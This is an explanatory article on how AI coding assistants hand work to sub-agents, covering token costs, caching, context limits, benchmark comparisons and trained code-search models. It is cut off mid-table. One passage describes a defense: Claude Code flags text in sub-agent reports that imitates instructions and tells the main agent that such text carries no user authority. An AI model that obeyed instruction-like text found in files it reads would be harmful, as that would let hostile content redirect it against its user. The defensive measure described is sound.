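# Sub-agents in AI coding assistants: cost, consistency, oversight and dependence on a single model

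## How a coding assistant hands work to sub-agents

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to read, write and run code for a developer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. The developer types a request in ordinary language, and the assistant searches the project's files, edits them and runs the tests. Many assistants now divide this work among several agents. A main agent talks to the user, leads the task and starts sub-agents for pieces of the work, such as finding the relevant files, running the tests or looking for security holes. Each sub-agent has its own conversation and its own tools. It may also run on a different model, sometimes a small one that costs far less than frontier models, the most capable and expensive models on sale.

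The main agent writes a brief with instructions for one piece of work, and the sub-agent returns a report. Very little else passes between them, and both the savings and the risks of the hand-off result from this limited exchange.

### The loop underneath

A language model on its own only produces text, so it relies on surrounding software, called the harness, to act. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the tools it can call, such as a file search or a command line. The model answers with text, a tool call, or both. The harness runs any tool call, adds the result to the end of the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an open-source coding agent called OpenDev, whose loop also ends when the model calls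 a special tool to declare the task finished, when three attempts to recover from an error fail, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. OpenDev also checks the last 20 tool calls and steps in when the same call with the same arguments appears three times. Bui added this check after seeing agents get stuck, for instance by repeatedly trying to read a file that did not exist.

The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness has to send everything again each time. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, each request contains the standing instructions, the project's notes, every earlier message and every earlier tool result. Providers measure and price this text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.

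The number of tokens the model reads grows quickly because it rereads the whole conversation with each request. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a Claude Code session with illustrative token counts. Before the developer types anything, the conversation holds about 7,850 tokens of instructions, notes and tool listings. The developer's request to fix a login bug adds 45. The model then reads four files and runs one search, and two project rules load automatically, which brings the conversation to about 16,000 tokens. If each of those five tool calls takes a separate request, the model has by then read roughly 75,000 tokens across six requests.

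The context window, the most text a model can take into account at one step, limits how long this can continue. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Subagents* that the usual maximum is around 1,000,000 tokens and that benchmarks frequently show better results below 200,000. So quality can suffer long before the window is full. OpenAI's *Subagents* distinguishes context pollution, in which logs and search results bury the useful information, from context rot, in which the model performs worse as less relevant detail fills the conversation. The two overlap, and people often use "context rot" for both. Coding is prone to it because the tools produce so much text. Reading a single file can add 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, by Bui's count, and a test run can produce thousands of lines.

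One remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with something shorter. OpenDev starts replacing old tool results with brief references when the context window is 80 percent full, and has a model summarise the conversation at 99 percent. Compaction loses detail. After it runs in Claude Code, for example, the model no longer has the exact code it read earlier. Delegation keeps the clutter out of the main conversation from the start.

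Prompt caching also makes the loop cheaper by reducing repeated reading. The provider stores the processed form of each request, and when the next request begins with exactly the same text, it reuses that work and charges a much lower rate for it. The match ends at the first difference, so if something changes near the top, the provider must reprocess everything after it. Claude Code therefore puts the text that rarely changes first and the newest messages last. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, stored text expires after five minutes by default, and each request that uses it restarts the five minutes. Each model has its own cache, so a developer who switches models halfway through a conversation pays the full rate for the new one to read the entire history.

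### One question from brief to report

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, "where are login tokens refreshed?" (A login token is the credential that keeps a user signed in, not a unit of text.) The main agent can search for the answer itself or call a tool that starts Explore, Claude Code's built-in sub-agent for searching code. The call includes a brief, which the main agent's model writes, and a level of thoroughness: quick, medium or very thorough.

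Willison prints a real brief from one of his sessions, in which Claude Code had to find the code behind a page that displays differences between versions of a text. It named four kinds of code to find, three directories to check and five keywords to search for. An invented brief for the login question, on the same pattern, might run:

> Find the code that refreshes login tokens. Search src/api and src/lib for refreshToken and similar names, and follow the imports. Return file paths and line numbers, the order in which the code issues the new token and cancels the old one, and any tests that cover this.

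The harness now opens a new conversation. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it starts with the sub-agent's own instructions, a few facts about its environment, such as the working directory, and the brief. It doesn't include the developer's earlier messages, the files the main agent has already read, or the notes Claude Code keeps from past sessions. Most sub-agents also load a snapshot of the repository's state and CLAUDE.md, the file where a team records its project's conventions. Explore skips both to keep research fast and cheap. If CLAUDE.md has a rule to ignore a directory of third-party code, Explore won't see it unless the brief repeats it.

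Claude Code can also create a fork, a sub-agent that inherits the whole main conversation instead of starting clean. The main agent has less to explain to a fork, but the fork begins with all the clutter in that conversation.

Explore then runs the same loop as the main agent. It searches for refreshToken, opens the files that turn up, follows an import into another file and looks for tests. In Anthropic's simulated session, where the main agent did a search of this kind itself, the search results came to 600 tokens and the four files to 6,900. Once the sub-agent's model answers in plain text, without a tool call, the harness takes that text as the report. Another invented example:

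> refreshToken() in src/lib/tokens.ts (lines 40–78) issues the new token. src/api/auth.ts calls it at line 112, after cancelling the old token. auth.test.ts covers login but not refresh.

The main agent receives only this report and a short trailer with token counts and the running time. The search results, file contents and any wrong turns stay in the sub-agent's conversation, where the developer can look them up. Claude Code also scans the report before passing it on, because a file the sub-agent read may contain text that imitates instructions. The scan marks such text without removing it, and a header warns the main agent's model that nothing in the report has the user's authority.

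Later in the same simulation, a sub-agent reads 6,100 tokens of files on another question and returns a 420-token report. If a sub-agent had handled the login search and reported at that length, the main conversation would have grown by about 500 tokens, including the call that started the sub-agent, instead of 7,500. Every later request would have been about 7,000 tokens shorter. The saving is smaller if the developer also wants a fix. An agent should read a file before editing it (a rule in OpenDev's standing instructions), and the simulated fix changes auth.ts and its test file, which total 4,000 tokens. Delegation then keeps only the other two files and the search results out of the main conversation, a net saving of about 3,000 tokens.

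A sub-agent still has to do the reading, and its requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. OpenAI warns that runs with sub-agents use more tokens than comparable runs with one agent.

A report can also leave something out without any sign of it. If middleware.ts contains a second place that refreshes login tokens and Explore missed it, the report above would read the same. The main agent can check by opening the files, which loses much of the saving, or by starting another search. It cannot ask the first searcher a follow-up question. Claude Code lets the main agent resume most sub-agents with their history intact, but Explore and the planning sub-agent, Plan, run once and close. Claude Code also doesn't give ordinary sub-agents the tool for asking the user questions, so if "login token" could mean two things in this project, the sub-agent has to pick one.

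The main agent can keep working while its sub-agents run. In current versions of Claude Code, they run in the background by default, up to 20 at once, and each report arrives as a notification in a later turn. Sub-agents can also start their own sub-agents, down to three layers below the main conversation. A finding from the bottom layer then passes through three reports to reach the main agent, and each report may leave out detail.

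### Instructions, tools and a model

In OpenDev, a sub-agent is an instance of the same code as every other agent. Agents differ only in what the harness supplies at the start: a set of instructions, a list of permitted tools and, optionally, a different model. An earlier version had separate kinds of agent for planning, exploring and building web pages, but Bui dropped that design because some jobs needed a mixture of them.

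Claude Code and Codex define sub-agents in much the same way. For Claude Code, a developer writes a short text file with a name, a description and instructions, and can also specify a list of tools and a model. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a Codex file must also have a name, a description and instructions. It can set the model, its reasoning effort and limits on what the sub-agent may access, and Codex takes any missing settings from the parent session. Willison noted the similarity in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, when OpenAI made the feature generally available in March 2026.

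Claude Code's main agent chooses a sub-agent by matching the task against each sub-agent's description. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends stating in the description when to use the sub-agent. For example, "Reviews code for security issues before commits" works better than "security expert". According to the same guide, having many specialists makes the automatic choice less reliable. Codex starts sub-agents less readily. Until at least June 2026, it did so only when the user explicitly asked. OpenAI has since loosened the rule to allow requests in a project's instruction file too.

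As of late November 2026, Explore runs on the same model as the main conversation, with one exception. When the main conversation runs on Fable, Anthropic's top model, Explore runs on the less expensive Opus for developers who connect through a Claude subscription, an Anthropic Console account or certain gateways. It stays on Fable for those who connect through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. Older accounts, which describe Explore as running on Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, are now misleading. Proxify's *context management*, a guide from early 2026, recommends Explore for broad searches on the basis that it uses Haiku.

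A developer who wants Haiku for searching now has to specify it, either by defining a sub-agent named Explore with that model or by setting it as the model for every sub-agent. By default, a sub-agent on Haiku starts its own sub-agents on Haiku too. A sub-agent's model also determines the size of its context window, so a cheaper model may have less room for what it reads.

Codex sub-agents likewise inherit the parent's model unless someone sets another. OpenAI suggests the cheaper gpt-5.6-terra for exploration and other reading, and gpt-5.6-luna for narrow, repetitive jobs. A reply to Marcin_Miler in *Subagents are spawned with old models (opus 4.5, sonnet 4.5)*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes the same inheritance for Cursor's exploring sub-agents. So a team that keeps the defaults mostly gets shorter main conversations, and little or no work on small models. Shorter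 conversations and smaller models are separate sources of savings, and anyone making a claim about the cost of sub-agents needs to specify which one they mean.

### The usual roles

Explorers find code without changing it. Planners also read without editing the project, but they return a proposal. OpenDev's Planner writes a seven-part file that includes the goal, the files to modify and the risks, and the user approves it or sends it back. Bui adopted this design after an earlier one sometimes left the main agent stuck in a planning mode, unable to edit anything.

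A test runner executes the project's tests and reports only the failures. This job is nearly ideal for a sub-agent because the full output can be very long and little of it is useful. Security scanners search code for vulnerabilities, and teams often run them alongside other sub-agents. One of OpenAI's sample prompts assigns three sub-agents to work in parallel, one each on security risks, test gaps and maintainability, and then calls for a combined summary with file references.

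Reviewer sub-agents read a finished change and look for faults. Anthropic argues that starting with an empty conversation helps them because they do not inherit the assumptions of the session that produced the code. That seems right for assumptions made in the conversation, but a reviewer running on the same model still has that model's weaknesses.

Anthropic considers it a strong signal to delegate when a task involves exploring ten or more files or doing three or more independent pieces of work. It advises against delegating small fixes, chains in which each step needs the full output of the one before, and parallel edits to the same file. OpenAI similarly recommends starting with tasks that mostly involve reading. Willison is less enthusiastic about specialist sub-agents. He thinks the main agent is perfectly capable of reviewing and debugging its own work if it has the tokens to spare,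 and that the chief value of a sub-agent is saving space in the main agent's context.

### Why sub-agents get fewer tools

Early versions of OpenDev gave sub-agents the same tools as the main agent. Bui reports three problems with this: context pollution, confusion between the agents' roles, and conflicts when the main agent and a sub-agent tried to update the to-do list at the same time.

Tool descriptions cause part of the pollution. A model can call only the tools described in its context, and each description takes up space and adds another possible action. An explorer with editing tools can start fixing the code it was supposed to find. The to-do list caused another problem, because two loops were both updating it without seeing each other's conversations.

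Bui gave each sub-agent only the tools for its role and reserved the to-do list for the main agent. The harness omits the descriptions of withheld tools, so the model does not attempt calls that the harness would refuse. This restriction also limits the damage from mistakes. For example, an explorer without tools for writing files cannot accidentally modify one.

OpenDev's early explorers also read the same files repeatedly because their instructions did not tell them when to stop. Bui added explicit stopping conditions, including to stop once the evidence is clear and immediately if they reread a file. Bui credits the restricted tools with better focus and efficiency, and the stopping conditions with preventing endless searches. These lessons come from building one system, without a controlled comparison, though a fault like the conflict over the to-do list can be diagnosed without statistics.

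### Routers, cascades and indexes

Other designs are also meant to avoid using an expensive model for everything, and discussions of cost often group them with sub-agents. The login question helps to distinguish them.

A router picks one model for a whole request before the work begins. A question like "Where are login tokens refreshed?" looks easy, so a router would probably send it to a small model, which would do all the searching and answering. Because one model does all the work, no details can be lost in a brief or report. But the router has to estimate how hard the request is before any model has looked at the code.

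The caching rule also applies when a coding assistant switches models in the middle of a conversation. Claude Code's opusplan setting uses Opus for planning and the cheaper Sonnet for carrying out the plan, and Anthropic notes that each change of mode starts a fresh cache. A sub-agent on another model has its own conversation, so it leaves the main agent's cache intact. With a five-minute lifetime, though, that cache may expire while the main agent waits for a slow report.

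OpenDev lets the user assign different models to five kinds of work: acting, thinking before acting, criticising that thinking, reading images and summarising old conversation. Bui calls this routing, but OpenDev picks the model by the kind of work, without estimating how hard the request is.

A cascade always tries the cheap model first and turns to the expensive one if the answer fails a check, so its quality depends on how well the check catches bad answers. The project's tests may be enough to check a code change, but there is often no comparable check for a search, since an answer that names only one of two relevant places looks complete. When the cheap model's answer fails the check, the user pays and waits for both attempts.

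Software builds a search index before anyone asks a question, by cutting the codebase into passages and storing each in a searchable form, commonly a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A question about refreshing login tokens can then bring up a function that "renews credentials", even though the words differ. A lookup is quick and needs no second model loop. But the passages usually go straight into the main conversation, relevant or not, and the index goes out of date as the code changes unless it is updated. An explorer reads the current files and can use what it finds in one to choose the next, but each step requires a model request. A team can combine the two by giving the explorer the index as one of its tools.

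## The arithmetic of splitting a task

A worked example with round numbers shows how much money a sub-agent can save by shortening the main conversation, and how much more it can save by running on a cheaper model.

### Why cost grows with the square of the number of steps

Suppose every step of a task adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, counting both the model's tool call and the result. The model reads 2,000 of these tokens on the second request, 4,000 on the third and 198,000 on the hundredth. Over 100 steps it reads 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99), or 9.9 million tokens, although the conversation never exceeds 200,000. For n steps the sum in brackets is n(n − 1)/2, which is close to n²/2 when n is large. Over 200 steps the model therefore reads 39.8 million tokens, about four times as many.

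exe.dev's *expensively quadratic*, a blog post by the company behind a coding agent called Shelley, breaks down one ordinary conversation that cost $12.93. By the end, reading cached text made up 87 percent of the total. The post adds that the cost really depends on the number of tokens multiplied by the number of requests. An agent that needs a whole file should therefore read it in one call instead of five.

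Actual bills grow less steeply than the square of the number of steps, because some costs, such as reading each token for the first time and writing each output token, rise only in proportion to the number of steps. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published coding-agent runs with caching included. Cost rose with the number of turns to the power 1.23, so twice as many turns meant about 2.3 times the cost. The number of turns explained 84 percent of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), and the average size of tool results explained 4 percent. Part of the 84 percent is automatic, as Kumar acknowledges, because the cost of a run is a sum over its turns.

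The number of turns is also hard to predict. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the same task with the same settings took from 7 to 18 turns. By the formula above, the longest run involved about seven times as much reading as the shortest.

### A worked example

Suppose that 60 of the 100 steps are exploration and the main agent hands them to a sub-agent at the start. The sub-agent reads 3.54 million tokens in its own conversation and returns a 500-token report. The main agent reads 1.56 million tokens over its other 40 steps, plus 20,000 for reading the report 40 times. The total is 5.12 million, 48 percent less than with a single agent.

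When one agent does everything, each step re-reads the 2,000 tokens from every earlier step, so each pair of steps adds 2,000 tokens of reading. Giving the exploration to a sub-agent removes every pair made up of one exploratory step and one other step, which saves 60 × 40 × 2,000 = 4.8 million tokens, less the 20,000 for the report. The order makes little difference, because if the exploration comes first, the main agent no longer re-reads it, and if it comes last, the sub-agent no longer re-reads the main agent's work. The saving depends much more on the share of steps handed over, since 5 steps out of 100 would remove only 5 × 95 pairs, or 950,000 tokens of reading.

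The dollar costs here assume $2 per million new tokens and $0.10 per million cached tokens, the rates OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. For the small model, they assume $0.039 per million new tokens and a tenth of that for cached tokens, the rates *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) gives for Qwen3.8-27B-FP8, a model that fits on one workstation graphics card.

| Who does the 60 exploratory steps | New input tokens | Cached input tokens | Input bill |
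|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 198,000 | 9,702,000 | $1.37 |
| Sub-agent on the same model | 196,500 | 4,923,500 | $0.89 |
| Sub-agent on the small model | 196,500 | 4,923,500 | $0.33 |

Without caching, the first two bills would be $19.80 and $10.24, so the sub-agent would save $9.56, or 48 percent. With caching, it saves 48 cents, or 35 percent. Splitting the task reduces only re-reading, which caching has already made cheap. The number of new tokens hardly changes, because one of the agents still has to read each file once.

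A larger cache discount further reduces the percentage saved by splitting a task. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, cached text costs a tenth as much as new text on most Claude models, but only a fortieth as much on Claude Fable 5.2. The same split would save 41 percent of the input bill when cached text costs a tenth as much, and 27 percent when it costs a fortieth.

Using the small model changes the result much more. Its 60 steps cost about 2 cents, compared with 58 cents on the main agent's model. The main agent's own 40 steps account for 31 cents of the new 33-cent total, so an even cheaper small model would barely reduce the bill. Any further saving has to come from the main agent taking fewer steps.

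### What the example leaves out

Output costs $10 per million tokens on the main model and $1.25 on the small one. If the model writes 400 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, output adds $0.40 to the bill when the main agent works alone. A sub-agent on the same model would write about as much, so delegating to it would not reduce this cost.

Each agent also has its own start-up text, about 7,850 tokens in Anthropic's simulated session. Splitting the task doesn't change the number of requests, so the extra cost is that of reading a second start-up text for the first time, about 1.5 cents if it is as long as the first. That is negligible for a 60-step search, but it can exceed the savings in a short task. Handing over 3 steps out of 10, for example, saves less than half a cent of re-reading.

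OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal input price for new text that it caches for reuse, which here means $2.50 per million tokens instead of $2.

With all three items included, the task costs $1.96 with the main agent alone, $1.50 with a sub-agent on the same model, and $0.61 with a sub-agent on the small model. The savings are now 23 percent with the same model and 69 percent with the small one. Gu and Lin measured savings of 43 to 62 percent on three sets of coding tasks, somewhat less than the 69 percent calculated here.

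The example's mix of costs is fairly realistic. Cached input makes up 53 percent of the $1.96, new input 26 percent and output 20 percent. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of recorded Claude Code and Codex sessions, cached input accounts for 58.6 percent of cost. In *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), output made up 19 to 38 percent of the cost of the runs priced with a 90 percent cache discount.

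The step size is less realistic. The median tool result in Kumar's runs was only 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness. Smaller steps would reduce every dollar figure and make the fixed start-up text a larger share of the cost.

Some prices also depend on request length. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much when a request exceeds 100,000 tokens. On Haiku, the input for the 60-step search would cost about 9 cents, and the last nine requests would account for more than half of that. Two 30-step searches would cost 3 cents in total.

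If the main agent's cache expires while it waits for a slow sub-agent to report, reading a 40,000-token history again costs 8 cents instead of 0.4 cents. This is less likely with OpenAI's default cache lifetime of 30 minutes than with Anthropic's of 5 minutes.

Repeated reading costs more than any of these if the main agent does much of it (a later section covers how often this happens). If the main agent repeats 10 of the 60 exploratory steps after receiving the report, the saving on the same model falls from 35 to 26 percent of the input bill. The saving disappears at about 32 repeated steps. With the small model, the main agent could repeat nearly all 60 steps before losing money.

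In a complete failure, the report is useless and the main agent does all 100 steps itself. The input then costs $1.95 if the sub-agent ran on the same model and $1.39 if it ran on the small one. On these figures, delegating to the same model saves money on average if fewer than 45 percent of hand-offs fail. For the small model, the limit is about 98 percent. Failures that the main agent notices are therefore a weak argument against cheap sub-agents. An unnoticed failure may lead to a wrong fix, whose cost the token bill does not include.

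The example also assumes that the agents take the same steps however they divide the work. Yang and colleagues found that this assumption can be badly wrong for a related technique, which shortens the conversation by hiding old tool results. They calculated that two careful versions would cut costs for one model by 3 to 22 percent if the agent's steps stayed the same. But in new runs, the agent worked for longer because of the missing information. None of the 33 combinations of method, model and harness they tried was cheaper than leaving the conversation alone across the whole range of current prices.

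Hiding text also breaks the cache, a cost that delegation avoids. In an example from Yang and colleagues, deleting a 1,000-token result that has 5,000 tokens after it saves money only if at least 45 more requests follow.

Kumar derives a similar break-even rule for a smaller kind of delegation, in which the main agent takes every step itself but a cheap model condenses individual tool results. In the simplest case, this saves money if the number of remaining turns exceeds the cheap model's price for new text divided by the main model's price for cached text. At the example's prices, that ratio is 0.039/0.10, or 0.39, so one remaining turn is enough. But when Kumar simulated condensing only the largest results, costs rose in two of the four combinations of model and harness. Large results were rare and often came too late in the run. This finding doesn't apply directly to explorers, which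 take whole steps out of the main conversation.

### Where a task can be split

The example rests on the assumptions that the exploration could be separated from the rest of the task and that 500 tokens would hold everything the main agent needed from it. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) gives a formal account of when a task can be divided.

They represent a completed run as a graph in which each step is a point. An arrow leads from an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the history would make the later action noticeably worse. They assume that every step except the last contributes to some later step, which ensures that the graph is connected. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal would split the graph in two.

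If the login search ends with the location of refreshToken() and only one later step uses anything from the search, the arrow to that step is a bridge. If a second later step also relies directly on the search, neither arrow is a bridge, because removing one leaves the other to connect the search to the rest of the work.

Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting a run at a bridge and giving each side to its own agent never raises the total context cost. They define this cost as the tokens each step re-reads, added up over all steps, which comes to 9.9 million in the example. A single agent re-reads every earlier step at each new step, including those on the other side of the bridge. After the cut, the receiving agent needs only one step from the other side, the one where the arrow starts, and only from the point when it becomes relevant. A single agent would have re-read that step anyway, so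 the total cannot rise. In the example, the cut removes 4.8 million tokens of re-reading and adds back at most 80,000, for one 2,000-token step read 40 times. The same argument applies to each further bridge.

The proof assumes that the whole path is known and that nothing compresses the conversation. An agent deciding whether to delegate knows only the steps so far and has to guess where the bridges will be. The formula also omits start-up instructions, briefs and cache prices, and it assumes that splitting the task doesn't change the steps taken.

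The theory is too strict in one respect: a sub-agent's report can serve several later steps, so a hand-off can be useful even where the graph has no bridge. The theory also can't show that a sub-agent will find the right answer or include it in the report. But it identifies which splits of a known path are safe in terms of tokens, and it explains why a task with many links between its parts is a poor candidate for splitting.

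### The test on four benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues then compared five systems on four benchmarks, using Codex as the harness. Terminal Bench 2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and NL2Repo Bench requires an agent to write an entire Python library from a specification. Deep Research Bench II tests research reports, and AgentIF-OneDay tests everyday tasks. One system was a single agent, and three were existing multi-agent methods. Of these, TDAG and DynTaskMAS break a task into subtasks, while Graph-of-Agents combines answers from agents with different roles. The fifth system was their own method, SAIGE. It tries to predict bridges during the run and starts a sub-agent only where it predicts one. Each multi-agent system could use up to four agents, all on the same language model.

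| Benchmark | Model | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| NL2Repo Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
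| Deep Research Bench II | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

On the two coding benchmarks, the existing methods scored below the single agent in all 12 comparisons. On research and everyday tasks, they scored above it in 9 of 12, and all three exceptions involved Graph-of-Agents. SAIGE roughly matched the single agent on coding and beat every other system on the research and everyday benchmarks.

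Contrary to what the proof might suggest, the existing methods used more input tokens than the single agent in 22 of 24 comparisons. Real agents split tasks in the wrong places and take extra steps to coordinate, and the proof assumes they do neither. SAIGE used less input than the single agent in five of eight comparisons but more output in all eight. On the research benchmark with DeepSeek, it used 60 million fewer input tokens and 13 million more output tokens. At the prices in the worked example, the extra output would cost $130, while the reduced input would save at most $120.

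Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak coding results to tightly linked steps. In one task, an agent had to compile the game Doom for a simulated processor. The right compiler settings depended on the processor's memory layout, but the division into subtasks left out that link. One agent kept adjusting the wrong settings while another kept rebuilding and testing, and neither could make progress. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from analysing runs after the fact, and the step-by-step comparison covers only one command-line run and one everyday run.

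These methods also split the whole task, including writing the code, so the results are stronger evidence against splitting the coding than against delegating a search while the main agent makes the changes. Because every agent in a given run used the same model, the test does not show whether a cheaper sub-agent would have been worth a small loss in quality.

Adding agents did not reliably help. The everyday tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, which suggests three or four natural parts. SAIGE scored best on these tasks with a limit of four agents. Raising the limit to six lowered its score with DeepSeek from 71.8 to 64.0 and nearly doubled its input, from 185 million tokens to 352 million. Letting sub-agents start their own sub-agents also lowered the score, to 66.4 with one extra layer and 63.2 with two.

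## Experiments with models trained to search code

Code search is a convenient task for training a small model because researchers can score the model's answer against the files that a known fix changed. Several groups have used these scores to train models that only search code.

### SWE-grep and the basic design

Much of this work follows SWE-grep, a model released in October 2025 by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and the code editor Windsurf. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* that Cognition's agents often spent more than 60 percent of their initial work on a request finding code.

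SWE-grep can search text, match file names and read files, but cannot edit anything. It makes up to eight tool calls at once, whereas most agents make one or a few and wait for the results before choosing the next. It has at most four turns, the last of which is for the answer. A turn is one request to the model and the tool calls that follow. To find where a project refreshes login tokens, the model might use its first turn to search for five different spellings of "refresh token", list every file with "auth" in its name and open two likely files. When Pan and colleagues raised the number of parallel searches from four to eight, the model performed equally well in four turns instead of six.

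The answer is a list of files and line ranges, with no summary. Pan and colleagues had two reasons for this. A small model's summary may draw a wrong conclusion and mislead the main agent, and a program can score a list of locations far more easily than free text. There is separate evidence that summaries lose too much. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026), source code was enough to answer 60 percent of the test questions and prose summaries about 9 percent. It made no difference whether a frontier model or a model with 3 billion parameters had written the summaries. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

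Cognition tested SWE-grep inside Windsurf on difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects with hidden tests for the fixes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model, the agent solved the same number of tasks in much less time. Part of the speed came from the specialised chips on which Cognition ran SWE-grep at more than 650 tokens per second, compared with 140 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

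### Precision, recall and the F score

Precision is the share of listed files that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant files that are listed. Suppose a login bug involves four files. One explorer lists two files, both relevant, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Another lists all four relevant files and four irrelevant ones, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

The F score combines the two numbers. With P for precision and R for recall, the formula is

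F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

where β sets the balance. At β = 1 the two count equally, and the result is the F1 score. A smaller β favours precision, and a larger β favours recall.

| Explorer's list | Precision | Recall | F1 | F with β = 0.5 | F with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two files, both relevant | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Eight files, four relevant | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

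SWE-grep's developers chose β = 0.5. In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the same choice for a 14-billion-parameter explorer, which they trained with the same limits of eight calls and four turns. They argue that an irrelevant file fills the main agent's context and distracts it, whereas the main agent can often find a missing file with its own tools.

This argument depends on whether the main agent can search beyond the list. In *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) compare five untrained models as explorers and distinguish a soft hand-off from a hard gate. With a soft hand-off, the main agent can still search everywhere, so it can recover if the explorer omits a file. With a hard gate, it can open only the listed files and cannot recover from an omission.

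Even in a soft hand-off, the main agent has to notice the omission. A failing test may reveal it during a bug fix, but a search for every use of an unsafe function has no such check. Weighting precision above recall seems wrong for exhaustive searches like this, including most security scans.

The scores also depend on what counts as relevant. The usual reference is the files or lines that the human fix changed, which omits files a developer needs to read but doesn't edit. Chen and colleagues tried to include those files by using 67,074 recorded runs of coding agents. They added a file to the reference if an agent had opened it and then reasoned about its contents at some length, and they used a language model to filter out irrelevant cases.

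### How FastContext learns to search

FastContext is an explorer from Microsoft and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In *FastContext*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how much a frontier model explores by itself, using 300 runs of GPT-5.4 on coding tasks. Reading and searching took up 56 percent of the turns that used tools and 46.5 percent of the tokens. The median run spent six consecutive turns exploring, with 15.5 tool calls, before its first edit. Failed runs explored for an average of 8.3 turns before editing, compared with 6.7 for successful runs, but harder tasks need more searching.

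FastContext's explorer has three tools: Read, Glob for matching file names and Grep for searching text. The main agent starts it with a question in plain language and gets back file locations such as "/src/router.py:42-58 (Router definition)". Zhang and colleagues trained it in two stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. The team collected 2,954 examples from searches by Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three nearly equal groups. One group shows only the first turn, with several varied searches at once. Another shows whole searches, and the third shows how to turn the retrieved files into a short list of line ranges. For each example, training minimises

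loss = −Σ mₜ × log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

averaged over all examples. Here x is the conversation so far, yₜ is the next token of the example, and p is the probability the model gives that token. The loss falls as the model finds the example's tokens more probable. The factor mₜ is 1 for text that Sonnet wrote and 0 for everything else, so the explorer learns which searches to make without learning to predict what the files contain.

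Imitation doesn't directly reward finding the right code. The second stage, reinforcement learning, does. For each of 400 prompts, the explorer makes 16 attempts, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The score for an attempt is

R = F1(files) + F1(lines) + r(parallel) − r(format)

The first term compares the files in the answer with those changed by the known fix, and the second does the same for line ranges. Both use the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, unlike the scores used for SWE-grep and CodeGrep. The term r(parallel) is 1 if the turn with the most tool calls has four to six of them, and 0 otherwise. The penalty r(format) is 10 if the answer lists no locations or more than 20, if any line of the answer is malformed, or if any turn has more than six tool calls.

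An attempt with an F1 of 0.67 for files and 0.40 for lines, and five calls in its busiest turn, scores 0.67 + 0.40 + 1 = 2.07. One malformed line would reduce that to −7.93. The 1-point bonus for parallel calls is worth as much as a perfect list of files, though Zhang and colleagues call it small. Its influence should fade once every attempt earns it, because training compares attempts only within the same group.

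The team tested the explorers alone on SWE-bench Verified, with F1 scores multiplied by 100. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's file-level F1 score from 62.6 to 70.6 after the first stage and 71.5 after the second. GPT-5.4 scored 72.3 with the same tools. The small model's function-level F1 score rose only from 37.8 to 38.5. It cited more of the right functions after training, which raised recall from 47 to 68 percent, but it also cited more wrong ones, and precision fell from 37 to 33 percent.

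### What FastContext changed for the main agent

Zhang and colleagues then gave FastContext to Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple coding agent that works through a terminal. They tested it with three main models on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 issues in several programming languages, and the team drew 200 harder issues from SWE-bench Pro. The score on both is the resolve rate, the share of tasks whose final code passes hidden tests. SWE-QA consists of questions about codebases, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers.

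Each main model was tested alone, with a second copy of itself as the explorer, and with trained explorers. The table gives the score and, in brackets, the change in the main agent's tokens. The trained explorer shown is the 4-billion-parameter model after both training stages.

| Main model | Benchmark | Alone | Same model explores | Trained 4B model explores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multilingual | 71.7 | 73.3 (−17%) | 74.7 (−26%) |
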